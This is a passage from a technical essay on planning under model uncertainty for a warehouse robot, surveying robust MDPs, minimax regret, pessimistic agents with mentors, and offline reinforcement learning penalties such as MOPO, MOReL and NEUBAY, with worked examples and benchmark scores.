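This equation adds a minimum to the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state to the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, under the best action. The minimum has the same effect as an opponent who picks the distribution after seeing the action. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) restates the main results of 2005. For any given policy the equation has exactly one solution, and a single policy that depends only on the current state is best from every starting state.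 A planner can find V by starting with any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

Suppose a robot is either moving or stuck, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Once stuck, it stays stuck and earns 0. While moving, it can drive slowly, which earns 0.6 per step and never gets it stuck, or fast, which earns 1 per step but gets it stuck with probability p at each step. Always driving slowly is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, and always driving fast is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.9p). The world model predicts that p is 0.02.

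| Possible values of p | Worst value of slow | Worst value of fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 only | 6 | 8.47 | fast |
| 0 to 0.05 | 6 | 6.90 | fast |
| 0 to 0.10 | 6 | 5.26 | slow |

Worst-case planning switches from fast to slow driving when the upper limit on p passes about 0.074. If the model was right, the robot gives up 2.47 by driving slowly. Minimax regret, choosing between the same two policies, would pick fast driving until the upper limit passed 0.44, because slow driving has a regret of 4 if p is 0.

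The planner switches to slow driving only because the set widened for fast driving alone. If the operator distrusts both predictions equally and lets each probability of getting stuck rise by up to e, slow driving is worth at least 0.6/(0.1 + 0.9e) and fast driving at least 1/(0.118 + 0.9e), which is larger for every e. When e is so large that any action might leave the robot stuck, the planner compares only the immediate rewards and drives fast. Worst-case planning produces caution only if the set reflects which actions are more uncertain, and a model without data from the hall doesn't reliably contain that information.

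Planners often build the set from all distributions within some distance of the model's prediction. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence as that distance. In its usual form, this divergence is infinite for any distribution that allows an outcome to which the model assigns zero probability. If the model assigns zero probability to a door being locked, so does every distribution in the set, however large the radius.

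Ignoring the set can also lead to poor worst-case performance. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) constructs a problem with only two possible models, in which the best policy for one of them has a much lower worst-case value than the robust policy. The gap and the largest possible value both grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ).

### Combinations that no real environment has

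The robust Bellman equation lets the opponent choose separately for each state and action. It is exact only if every combination of those choices is a possible environment. This condition, called rectangularity, often fails in practice.

Suppose a direct route runs through aisle 1 and then aisle 2, and is worth 10 when both are clear. A single cleaning cart stands in one of the aisles all day and lowers the route's value by 6. The operator doesn't know which aisle, but the direct route is worth 4 in either case. A detour is worth 3. An opponent who chooses separately for each aisle puts a cart in both, which makes the direct route worth −2. The planner therefore takes the detour, although the direct route is better whichever aisle the cart is in.

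*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) limits the number of states in which the opponent may depart from the expected behaviour. A limit of one gives the right answer in this example. But when the opponent must fix the departures in advance, deciding whether any policy can guarantee a given value is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves every such problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recounts that even calculating the worst-case value of a single policy is NP-hard for general sets that link different states. The proof uses a problem with only one action, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding the worst environment.

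*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the hardness to the links between states. With only one cart, the opponent's best choice in aisle 1 depends on what it leaves for aisle 2, so an equation for aisle 1 alone can't determine that choice. A step-by-step equation exists again if the opponent may pick a new member of the set at every step. But the opponent could then move the cart from aisle 1 to aisle 2 while the robot is on its way, and the direct route would again be worth −2.

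The shape of the set can affect the worst-case value more than robust planning does. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compares a set in which probabilities vary independently across states with one in which they vary together. At the largest of three set sizes, the ordinary policy had a worst-case value of 85.46 under the independent set and 90.04 under the linked one. Robust planning raised the value under the independent set only to 86.62 and left the other unchanged. Most of the apparent risk under the independent set came from combinations of probabilities that the linked set rules out.

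A planner can soften the worst case by attaching probabilities to the models and scoring each policy by, say, the average of its worst 10% of values. However, *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under some technical conditions, the worst case, the best case and the plain average are the only criteria based solely on the probability distribution of a policy's value that a planner can compute step by step.

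One of their examples helps explain why. A machine earns 1 per step while it runs, and after each step it keeps running with probability X, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, its average value is about 2.56 if X is fixed, but 1.82 if X is redrawn at every step. The worst value is 1 and the best is 10 in both cases. A step-by-step calculation in effect redraws X, so it gets the worst and best values right but gives the wrong average for a fixed X. The operator's hall is fixed, so this method cannot compute even the average. The theorem does not cover regret, because regret also depends on the best achievable value in each environment.

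### Why regret does not break up state by state

In a single known environment, regret does break up into steps. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, an earlier work by the lead author of the WAKER paper, derive an equation for it. Written with discounted rewards instead of their costs, the loss from taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards is

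gap(s, a) = V*(s) − [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V*(s′) ]

where V* is the best achievable value. For a policy that takes action a in state s,

regret(s) = gap(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) regret(s′)

Ignoring discounting, a robot that loses 3 at one junction and 2 at the next has a regret of 5. Regret is harder to handle over a set of environments because V* depends on the whole environment. An opponent who chooses the environment can raise the robot's regret by opening a shortcut that the robot never goes near.

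Rigter and colleagues propose letting the opponent choose a model separately at each step and adding up the resulting gaps. They state that this finds the exact minimax-regret policy when the set is rectangular, but the claim fails in a small example. A robot can take a ramp, which takes 8 minutes, or go instantly to a junction and choose between aisle C, which takes 1 or 11 minutes, and aisle D, which takes 5 or 11. The two aisles' times are independent, so the set is rectangular and contains four halls.

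| Time in C | Time in D | Best possible time | Regret of C | Regret of ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 11 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The maximum regret is 6 for aisle C, 7 for the ramp and 10 for aisle D, so C is the minimax regret choice without randomising. In the step-by-step calculation, the opponent uses the last hall for the first decision, where going to the junction loses 3 minutes compared with the ramp. At the junction it switches to the third hall, where choosing C loses 6 minutes compared with D. The total of 9 exceeds the ramp's 7, so the planner takes the ramp. But no single hall can produce both losses, because the first requires D to take 11 minutes and the second requires it to take 5. The proof by Rigter and colleagues shows that the opponent's choices always combine into some hall in the set. However, the algorithm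 uses the best times from the separate halls, and the proof doesn't account for the combined hall having its own best time.

*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for policies that depend only on the current state, finding the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard even for rectangular sets, for which maximin is easy. Checking that a given policy's maximum regret is below some number is coNP-hard, because the check has to rule out every environment in which regret might be higher. These results concern the hardest cases, so the problem might still be manageable for a particular warehouse.

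Part of the reason is that the robot's policy and the best policy can pass through the same uncertain place. If they share no uncertain place, the opponent can make conditions good for one policy and bad for the other, but a change to a shared place affects both. Engelen and colleagues give an example in which the difference between two policies' values is x(1−x)/(4−x), where x is an unknown probability. The difference is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, and peaks at about 0.072 near x = 0.54. A planner that tested only the extreme environments would rate the two policies as equally good.

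### How planners approximate minimax regret

One simplification is to assume that only the rewards are uncertain, as Huan Xu and Shie Mannor did in 2009. This requires knowing the effects of the robot's actions, and the operator of a robot in a new hall can't assume that knowledge.

In 2013, Asrar Ahmed and colleagues proposed two methods that also allow uncertain transitions, both using a finite sample of possible environments. One finds the exact best policy of a simple kind by solving an optimisation problem with integer variables, but it becomes slow as the problem grows. The other replaces regret with a myopic version, which compares each action's immediate reward with the highest immediate reward available at the same point. This version can miss serious mistakes. For example, a robot that turns into a dead-end aisle has no myopic regret at that turn if the turn has the highest immediate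 reward.

Rigter and colleagues restrict the opponent instead. The robot commits to a plan for n steps, the opponent picks one model for all n steps, and then both choose again. With n = 1, the opponent can switch models at every step. As n grows, the opponent becomes more like a real environment, which never changes, but the time needed to compute each plan can grow exponentially.

The experiments simulated medical treatment, disaster rescue and an underwater glider, with 12 hourly forecasts of real ocean currents as the glider's possible environments. The paper's method generally had a lower maximum regret than the others, and increasing n improved its results substantially. The exact method from 2013 also did well, but it found no solution to the medical problems within ten minutes. The myopic version did poorly. So the paper's method can still be useful despite the flaw in its proof,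 but the regret it calculates is a cautious estimate. The experiments measured maximum regret over at most 15 sampled environments and then over 100 new ones, so a worse environment may lie outside both samples.

In *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems*, Polatov and Sabag (2026) use a different benchmark for regret: a controller that can see some outside disturbances in advance. They assume the system's dynamics are known, and they find a step-by-step solution for this benchmark. In their examples, the resulting policies fall between ordinary and worst-case ones. Because the method assumes known dynamics, it is better suited to a robot working among unpredictable forklifts on a known floor than to one on an unknown floor.

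Engelen and colleagues prepare several policies in advance and choose among them after deployment. Their example is an actuator with an unknown slip level p between 0 and 1, for which a calibration c succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². Using only c = ½ gives a maximum regret of ¼. With 0, ½ and 1 available, the closest calibration is always within ¼ of p, so the maximum regret falls to 1/16. They also tested sets of policies on a simulated drone in uncertain wind and on data-centre cooling.

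| Policies in the portfolio | Regret, largest drone problem | Regret, data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.126 | 14.28 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 3.86 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.80 |

These figures are the largest regrets over 1,000 random settings, averaged over three repetitions, so the true maximum may be higher. They also assume that somebody picks the best policy in the portfolio for each environment. In the data-centre simulation, a standard trial-and-error method identified the best of ten policies in only about half of its attempts after 10,000 trial runs, although the policy it recommended was nearly as good as the best. An operator could use a portfolio in a new hall, but would have to do the trial runs there, and could not finish the selection if one of them wrecked the robot.

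### What robustness costs

Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, a paper from 2006, calculate how much ordinary performance a planner gives up for a better worst case. They call the best available guess at the parameters the nominal model. Their planner maximises

λ · (value in the nominal model) + (1 − λ) · (worst-case value)

for every weight λ between 0 and 1. This resembles Hurwicz's rule, with the nominal model in place of the best case. When only the rewards are uncertain, one linear programming method finds the solutions for all weights in a single pass, and the planner can look at the whole curve before choosing a point on it.

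One example is a machine that costs more to run as it wears out, with growing uncertainty about that cost. At each stage the owner either keeps running it or pays a known price to replace it. The policy that is best for the nominal model has an expected cost of 16.79 under that model and a worst-case cost of 29.28. For the policy that is best in the worst case, these costs are 18.76 and 25.68. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore lowers the worst-case cost by about 12% and raises the nominal cost by about 12%. Between these two policies, the first reductions in worst-case cost add the least to the nominal cost, so a planner can get part of the worst-case reduction for much less than half of the full increase in nominal cost.

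The method fails when transitions are uncertain, because the best action may then depend on how the agent reached its current state. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, two paths lead to the same final choice. One option is worth 5 for certain, and the other is worth 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. Suppose nominal and worst-case performance have equal weight. On the first path, the agent reaches the choice only in the worst case, since the nominal model would have led it elsewhere, so the certain option is better (5 against 4). On the second path, the agent reaches the choice under both models, so the uncertain option is better (8 + 4 against 5 + 5). A planner that considers only the current state can't choose differently on the two paths.

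Planning for the worst case sometimes sacrifices almost no performance in the nominal model. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) gives an example in which going left is slightly better than going right in the nominal model, but much worse after a small change in the transition probabilities. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) points out that several policies may have the same worst-case value and still differ under less hostile conditions. If two routes are both worth 4 in the worst hall, but one is worth 9 and the other 5 in an ordinary one, maximin ranks them equally. The paper's best-effort policies keep the best worst-case value and also perform as well as possible when the environment isn't fully adversarial.

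### An agent that plans for the worst of its likely models

All these methods require somebody to fix the set of environments in advance. Cohen and Hutter let the agent's beliefs determine the set. Their agent starts with a prior probability for each world model in a countable class, and for each possible policy of a mentor, who may be a human or a program known to be safe. The agent also has a setting β between 0 and 1. At every step it does the following:

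1. It updates the probabilities of the world models from everything it has observed, and those of the mentor's possible policies from what the mentor has done.
2. It ranks the world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds β.
3. It finds the policy with the highest minimum value over the models it has kept. That minimum is its pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world model and one mentor policy at random from its beliefs, and calculates the value of that mentor policy in that model.
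5. If this value exceeds the pessimistic value plus a random positive number, or if the pessimistic value is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

Suppose the agent considers four models, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. A risky act is worth 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in them, and a safe act is worth 0.5 in all four. With β = 0.85, the agent keeps the first two models, whose probabilities total 0.90. The risky act is worth at least 0.9 in both, so the agent chooses it. With β = 0.95, the agent also keeps the third model, where the risky act is worth only 0.1, so it chooses the safe act. The expected value of the risky act across all four models is 0.878, so choosing the safe act lowers expected value by 0.378. If the agent instead used minimax regret on the same three models, it would choose the risky act, because that act's maximum regret is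 0.4 and the safe act's is 0.5.

The set shrinks as evidence comes in. If the agent sees something four times as likely under the first two models as under the others, the combined probability of those two rises to about 0.97. This exceeds 0.95, so the third model drops out of the set, and the agent with β = 0.95 takes the risk as well.

A pessimistic agent might never collect such evidence on its own, so it has a mentor. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would take the risky act, and the random number in step 5 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic value is 0.5. If the agent draws the first model, the mentor's value is 0.5 higher than this, and the random number is below that difference 25% of the time. If it draws the second, the difference is 0.4 and the probability is 20%. In the other two models the mentor would do worse than 0.5, so the agent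 doesn't ask. The total probability that it asks is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.21.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy is in the long run worth at least as much as the mentor's from the same position, and the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns ½, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever β is.

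Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, for example a collision with a person. The class of world models has to include one that matches the true environment until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can distinguish this model from the true one, so the ratio between their probabilities never changes. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model in its set, and every plan that would cause E immediately has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

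(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior probability of the true environment and c is the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is or that it is bad.

The bound is useful only if the agent is extremely pessimistic. If w and c are both 0.01, the bound for β = 0.95 is 500, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 5% requires β = 0.999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent assigns the true environment a higher probability before taking over. If that raises w to 0.5, β = 0.99975 is enough.

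### Is the truth in the class, and is there a mentor?

If the true environment isn't in the class, w is 0 and the theorem gives no bound. This matters in practice when the class is small. For example, if the agent's only models were ten networks trained on the log of the driver with the radio, fast driving would score best under all of them, so the agent would drive fast at any β.

Cohen and Hutter's very large class of models avoids this problem but makes the calculations intractable, so they hope for workable approximations. Their proof requires that, for every simple event that hasn't happened yet, the class contain a model in which that event is catastrophic. Two apparent candidates for an approximation, ensembles of learned models and penalties on uncertain predictions, don't meet this requirement, because nothing about training a network to predict recordings would produce such models.

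The theorem also treats harmful and harmless events alike. Driving in the new hall is itself an event that has never happened, so an agent with a high enough β leaves the first drive to the mentor. Once the mentor has driven there, that event no longer restrains the agent. A more specific event, such as braking hard on the hall's wet ramp, takes longer to describe, so its c is smaller under a prior that favours simple models, and protection against it requires an even higher β.

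The mentor has to be competent in the new hall, because the theorem restricts only the agent. A human driver who doesn't know that the ramp is slippery can cause the accident, and the agent may later repeat it. The performance guarantee also depends on the mentor's competence. In the two-door problem, a mentor who doesn't know which door is good can do no better than the robot. Cohen and Hutter see an advantage in having the mentor act rather than supervise, since a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions without being able to recognise it when a machine starts one.

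The theory also doesn't limit how often the agent will ask. The probability of asking tends to zero, but the agent could still make thousands of requests in the first month, and the mentor has to be ready to answer at every step. Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bounds for such general environments. Kosoy's regret bound for an agent with an adviser assumes a finite set of models that includes the true one. For the operator, this amounts to having someone who knows the hall drive the robot there first, which supplies the missing data.

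## Penalising actions that the data do not cover

If someone who knows the hall drives the robot there for a week, the operator has recordings from the hall itself. The robot may still have to learn from those recordings alone, because experimenting could wreck it or injure someone. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning. A driver repeats some actions hundreds of times and never tries others. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means the planner lowers an action's estimated value more when the recordings contain less information about it.

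### A hundred trials against two

Suppose the driver crossed a loading zone by route A 100 times and by route B twice. Each crossing earned a reward between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far such an average is likely to be from the true value. After n independent trials, the distance is at most

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

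with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, this half-width is about 0.136 for A and 0.960 for B. Subtracting it from the average gives the lower confidence bound, which is 0.464 for A and −0.060 for B. A fully pessimistic planner picks the action with the highest lower bound, which is A.

A planner can also be less pessimistic by multiplying both half-widths by a weight below 1. The two lower bounds are equal at a weight of about 0.36, and below that the planner picks B. Suppose A is truly worth 0.6. The planner then loses 0.3 by picking A if B is worth 0.9, or by picking B if B is worth only 0.3. Two trials can't rule out that B is worth 0.3, because a route that earns 0.9 on a third of crossings and 0 on the rest is worth 0.3 but still averages 0.9 over two trials 11% of the time.

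Minimax regret instead uses the same intervals to compare how much better each route could be than the other. The 95% confidence interval for the value of A is 0.464 to 0.736, and the interval for B is 0 to 1. A could therefore be better by up to 0.736, and B by up to 0.536. By Manski's formula for dividing a population, the planner should take B with a probability of about 42%, which gives a maximum regret of 0.31, compared with 0.536 for always taking A.

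If B kept its average of 0.9, ten trials would be enough for a fully pessimistic planner to prefer it. But a robot that always takes A never adds to its two trials of B. A route that the driver never took has a lower bound of 0, the lowest possible reward, so the planner never chooses it as long as some recorded route has a positive lower bound.

If the intervals contain the true values, pessimism limits how much the planner can lose relative to any other action. The chosen action is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the other action's lower bound. The other action's true value is at most twice its half-width above its lower bound, so the planner loses at most that much. This limit is 0.27 relative to A and 1.92 relative to B, where it is vacuous.

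### The same worst case for optimists

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, prove that the kind of analysis behind that guarantee doesn't single out pessimism as the right rule for minimising maximum regret. They study rules that add α/√n to each action's average, where n is the number of trials of that action, and pick the action with the highest total. The rule is pessimistic if α is negative, optimistic if α is positive, and greedy if α is zero, meaning that it picks the action with the highest average.

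With k actions, of which the least tried has n_min trials, the maximum expected regret is at most

12 · √( ln(k/δ) / n_min )

for every α between −√(2 ln(k/δ)) and √(2 ln(k/δ)), where δ is a small number that depends on k and n_min. They also prove that no rule of any kind can have a maximum regret below a constant times 1/√n_min. The two limits differ only by a constant and a logarithmic factor, so all these rules are nearly optimal by this standard. The least-tried action dominates the worst case, because it could be excellent, which hurts the pessimist, or terrible, which hurts the optimist.

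This near-tie holds only up to constant factors, so one rule could still have several times the maximum regret of another. With two actions, the upper limit is also uninformative until the rarer action has had about 209 trials, and route B has had only two.

The rules perform very differently on particular problems. Xiao and colleagues show that the pessimistic rule does well if the data cover at least one good action thoroughly. The optimistic rule needs thorough data on every action that is worse than some good one, because otherwise it may pick an untested bad action. Pessimism therefore suits a log of a competent driver's routes. Optimism is better suited to a log in which someone tried all the bad routes and neglected the good one.

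Logs that favour the pessimistic rule are easier to obtain. If the data cover a random half of ten actions thoroughly and the rest barely, the pessimistic rule has a lower regret bound than the optimistic one in at least 99.6% of cases. With only two actions, one of them well covered, the guarantee drops to half of cases. These figures compare upper bounds on regret, but simulations with 100 actions confirmed that each rule has lower regret on some problems. No rule can be best on every problem, because for any rule that is optimal in one environment, Xiao and colleagues find another where its regret is arbitrarily larger than necessary.

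One justification for pessimism relies on weighting each environment by how hard it is to predict the best action's value from the data. If B is the best route, two trials leave its value almost unknown, so the planner's regret for missing it is heavily discounted. If A is the best route, its value is easy to predict from 100 trials, so the regret for picking B is discounted little. The pessimistic rule is optimal by this standard, but the standard discounts the mistake that a pessimistic planner typically makes. If B is better, the operator still loses 0.3 on every crossing, however hard that was to predict.

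### Pessimism inside a world model

In a problem with many steps, a planner can't count trials of every action in every situation, so it needs another measure of how far to trust the model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, short for model-based offline policy optimization, reduce the reward inside the model:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is the estimated error of the model's prediction for action a in state s, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The policy then trains inside the model with the reduced reward.

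Suppose u is never smaller than the true total variation error and real rewards lie between 0 and 1. By the argument behind the simulation lemma, an error of e in one prediction can change the later value by at most γe/(1−γ). Setting λ = γ/(1−γ) subtracts at least this much from the reward at the step where the error occurs, so a policy's value in the penalised model is never higher than its real value. For γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so the penalty for an error of just over 1% cancels even the highest possible reward for a step.

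In practice, Yu and colleagues train several networks, each of which predicts an average next state and a spread around it, and use the largest predicted spread as u. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they treat λ as a setting to tune. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, describes the uncertainty in methods of this type as disagreement among the networks, which is meant to measure ignorance. But the spread that Yu and colleagues use also includes randomness in the environment. An aisle where forklifts appear at random can therefore get a large penalty even if it has been thoroughly recorded. Fast driving would get almost no penalty from networks trained on the log of the driver with the radio.

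Rahul Kidambi and colleagues published MOReL the same year. When the networks disagree by more than a threshold about the result of an action, MOReL's model sends that action to an added stop state, which has a large penalty and no exit. Suppose a familiar route is worth 50, and a shortcut is worth 60 but starts with two unfamiliar steps. If MOPO subtracts 3 for each of these steps, the shortcut is still worth about 54 and the robot takes it. In MOReL's model, the first step of the shortcut leads to the stop state, so the robot takes the familiar route.

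RAMBO, which Rigter and colleagues published in 2022, needs no separate error estimate. It alternates between improving the policy and altering the model to lower the policy's value, while keeping the model close to the recorded transitions. The model therefore has to keep predicting roughly what the recordings show, but it can come to predict a collision for actions whose effects they don't show. This approximates the worst case over a set of models without listing them.

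In a hall with no recordings, these methods give little help. If u is equally high for every action and no policy can end the episode early, MOPO's penalty lowers every policy's value by the same amount, so the robot acts as it would without the penalty. In MOReL's model, every first action leads to the stop state, so all policies are equally bad. RAMBO's adversary has no recorded transitions to fit, so it can make every policy worthless. In practice u will differ between actions even in a new hall, but those differences come from how the networks happen to extrapolate.

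### Competing with the policies that the data cover

Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee like the one for the two routes. Let E(π) be the total estimated error along a policy's path through the model, with later steps counting for less. If u never understates the error, the learned policy π̂ satisfies, for every policy π,

V(π̂) ≥ V(π) − 2λ · E(π)

The earlier bound for an unpenalised planner also included errors along the chosen policy's path. The penalty removes these because the penalised model never overvalues a policy, leaving only the errors along the comparison policy's path. The planner can therefore have a very inaccurate model of the loading yard and still do nearly as well as any policy that stays out of it.

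With γ = 0.99 and an estimated error of 0.1% at every step of a policy's path, E is 0.1 and the learned policy's value is at most 19.8 below that policy's. If the model could be completely wrong about a single early step on the path, the bound is close to 198, which is uninformative when values can't exceed 100.

In 2021, Ying Jin and colleagues, and separately Paria Rashidinejad and colleagues, derived guarantees of this type from the amount of data. Rashidinejad's group compares how often a policy would visit each situation and action with how often the data contain it. If a policy would spend 10% of its time at a junction that makes up 0.1% of the recordings, the ratio is 100, and the guarantee is much weaker than for a policy with a ratio of 2. If the policy relies on something that never appears in the recordings, there is no guarantee of performing nearly as well as that policy. Pessimism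 is therefore guaranteed low regret only when the data cover the best policy. Otherwise, the guarantee is relative to the best policy that the data do cover, which may be poor.

Data can cover a policy even if no recorded episode follows it from start to finish. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, the recordings showed a simulated cheetah learning to run, and the new task also rewarded jumping. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO scored 4,017, and the same kind of planner without the penalty scored 2,971. In a second task, a four-legged robot had to run at a 30-degree angle instead of straight ahead. MOPO scored 2,531, and the unpenalised planner scored 14.

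Yu and colleagues also tested MOPO on 12 datasets from D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 100. MOPO beat the unpenalised planner on 11 of the 12 datasets, averaging 36.7 against 23.5. The exception was a dataset from a one-legged hopper that included expert behaviour, on which MOPO scored 24, the unpenalised planner 56, and simply copying the recorded actions 112. In theory, MOPO's learned policy should be almost as good as the policy that produced the data, because the model should be accurate where there are data, but the practical version can do far worse.

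### The methods in 2025 and 2026

The reduced reward is still commonly used. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents it as the generic form of pessimism for learned models. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines it with a different algorithm for training the policy, to use it on real robots. Most newer methods change how the planner estimates uncertainty or trains the model.

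*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) collects published results for many of these methods. On 12 D4RL datasets of running and hopping robots, a tuned version of MOPO averages 70.3 and RAMBO 68.9. MOBILE (2023), which checks whether the networks disagree about an action's value instead of its next state, averages 80.0. SUMO (2025), which uses the distance to the nearest recorded transitions, averages 81.5. VIPO (2025), which trains the model to predict values consistently as well as states, has the highest average, 83.6. On nine datasets from NeoRL, a similar collection with recordings of less varied behaviour, MOPO averages only 28.5 and VIPO 73.3.

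These figures come from different teams, which trained their policies for different numbers of steps. Researchers also usually tune each method by running its policies in the true environment, then report the best setting for each dataset. An operator could not tune a method this way for the new hall without collecting data there.

### Too much penalty and too little

Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY, a planner with no uncertainty penalty, and then added one to measure its effect on scores. They divided the uncertainty by its average over the recordings, so a penalty weight of 1 subtracts 1 from the reward at a step of average uncertainty. The table lists scores for different weights. The first four rows are averages over groups of tasks, and the rest are single datasets.

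| Recordings | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL running and hopping (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 54.2 | 52.2 | 105.8 | 74.0 | 64.8 |
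| Hopper, random actions | 24.5 | 48.2 | 40.1 | 31.6 | 18.8 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, human operators | 20.8 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 35.9 | 34.8 |
| Walker, random actions | 34.1 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| Hopper, recordings from its whole training | 110.6 | 110.9 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 28.8 |

With the heaviest penalty, the walker learned nothing from recordings of random actions, although it scored 34 with the same recordings and no penalty. In the maze, even the smallest penalty removed most of the score. Too small a penalty also did harm. The hopper trained on a half-trained policy's recordings scored about half as much with a weight of 0.04 as with 0.2. The best weight was 0.2 for that hopper, 0.04 for the hopper trained on random recordings and 1 for the pen, and the researchers could not tell this from the recordings in advance.

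The sweep is somewhat biased against penalties, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for a planner without one. A planner designed around a penalty might lose less. LEQ, a pessimistic method that uses low value estimates instead of an uncertainty penalty, averages 64.9 over all six maze datasets, compared with 28.8 for NEUBAY.

Removing the penalty from an ordinary planner usually fails for a different reason. Such planners simulate only a few steps from a recorded state, to keep the model's errors from accumulating, and then add an estimate of the last state's value. That state may not appear in the recordings, and overestimates of its value feed back into the next round of training. With γ = 0.99, the estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps and 0.08 after 256 steps. Long simulated runs therefore rely more on predicted rewards and less on the estimate.

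NEUBAY continues each imagined run until the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recordings, which often takes hundreds of steps. When Ni and colleagues limited runs to ten steps, the score for the hopper with expert recordings fell from 114.8 to 3.2. Long runs are therefore an alternative to a penalty for controlling inflated values, provided that the model stays accurate for that long. ADM-v2, a planner from 2026, combines the two by applying a penalty to imagined runs that last entire episodes, up to 1,000 steps. Its developers found that long runs help most when the penalty is strong.

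### Planning for the average model

NEUBAY takes a Bayesian approach, training 100 networks on the same recordings and treating them as equally probable descriptions of the environment. It draws one network for each imagined run, uses it throughout, and trains the policy to maximise average reward across all 100. The policy has a memory, so it can infer during a run which kind of environment it is in.

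Ni and colleagues show the advantage with a choice between two actions repeated 100 times. One action is worth 0.5 per round, and the recordings contain only that one. With a large enough penalty, the pessimistic agent repeats it for all 100 rounds and earns 50. The Bayesian agent tries the unrecorded action for a while and then settles on the better one. If it needs ten tries, it earns 3 less than the pessimistic agent when the unrecorded action is worth 0.2, and 30 more when that action is worth 0.8.

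The agent loses little by trying the unrecorded action only because it can go back, which it cannot do in the two-door problem. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical. The networks' predictions for the unrecorded action also depend on their random initial weights. If all 100 networks happened to predict a value below 0.5 for it, the Bayesian agent would have no reason to try it.

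On the benchmarks, planning without pessimism was competitive but not generally better. NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the D4RL running and hopping tasks, compared with VIPO's 83.6, and 64.7 on NeoRL, compared with 73.3. It set a new best score on 7 of 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets of poor behaviour and 5 of 7 datasets of mediocre behaviour with moderate variety, but only 3 of 15 datasets of mediocre behaviour with little variety.

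Learning during the run is the main benefit in the example with two actions, but it seems to explain little of this. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory, the average score fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL running and hopping tasks and rose slightly on NeoRL. In the maze it fell from 43.2 to 1.3, because the recordings didn't determine the maze's layout and the robot had to discover it while moving. An unfamiliar hall is more like the maze than like the running and hopping tasks.

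### Measuring gains over a baseline

All these planners still have to estimate absolute values. In 2016, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, Marek Petrik and Yinlam Chow proposed comparing each policy with a known baseline π_B instead, such as the policy already in use. The planner then solves

max over π of [ min over θ in Θ of ( V(π, θ) − V(π_B, θ) ) ]

This replaces the benchmark in minimax regret with a single policy that someone has already run.

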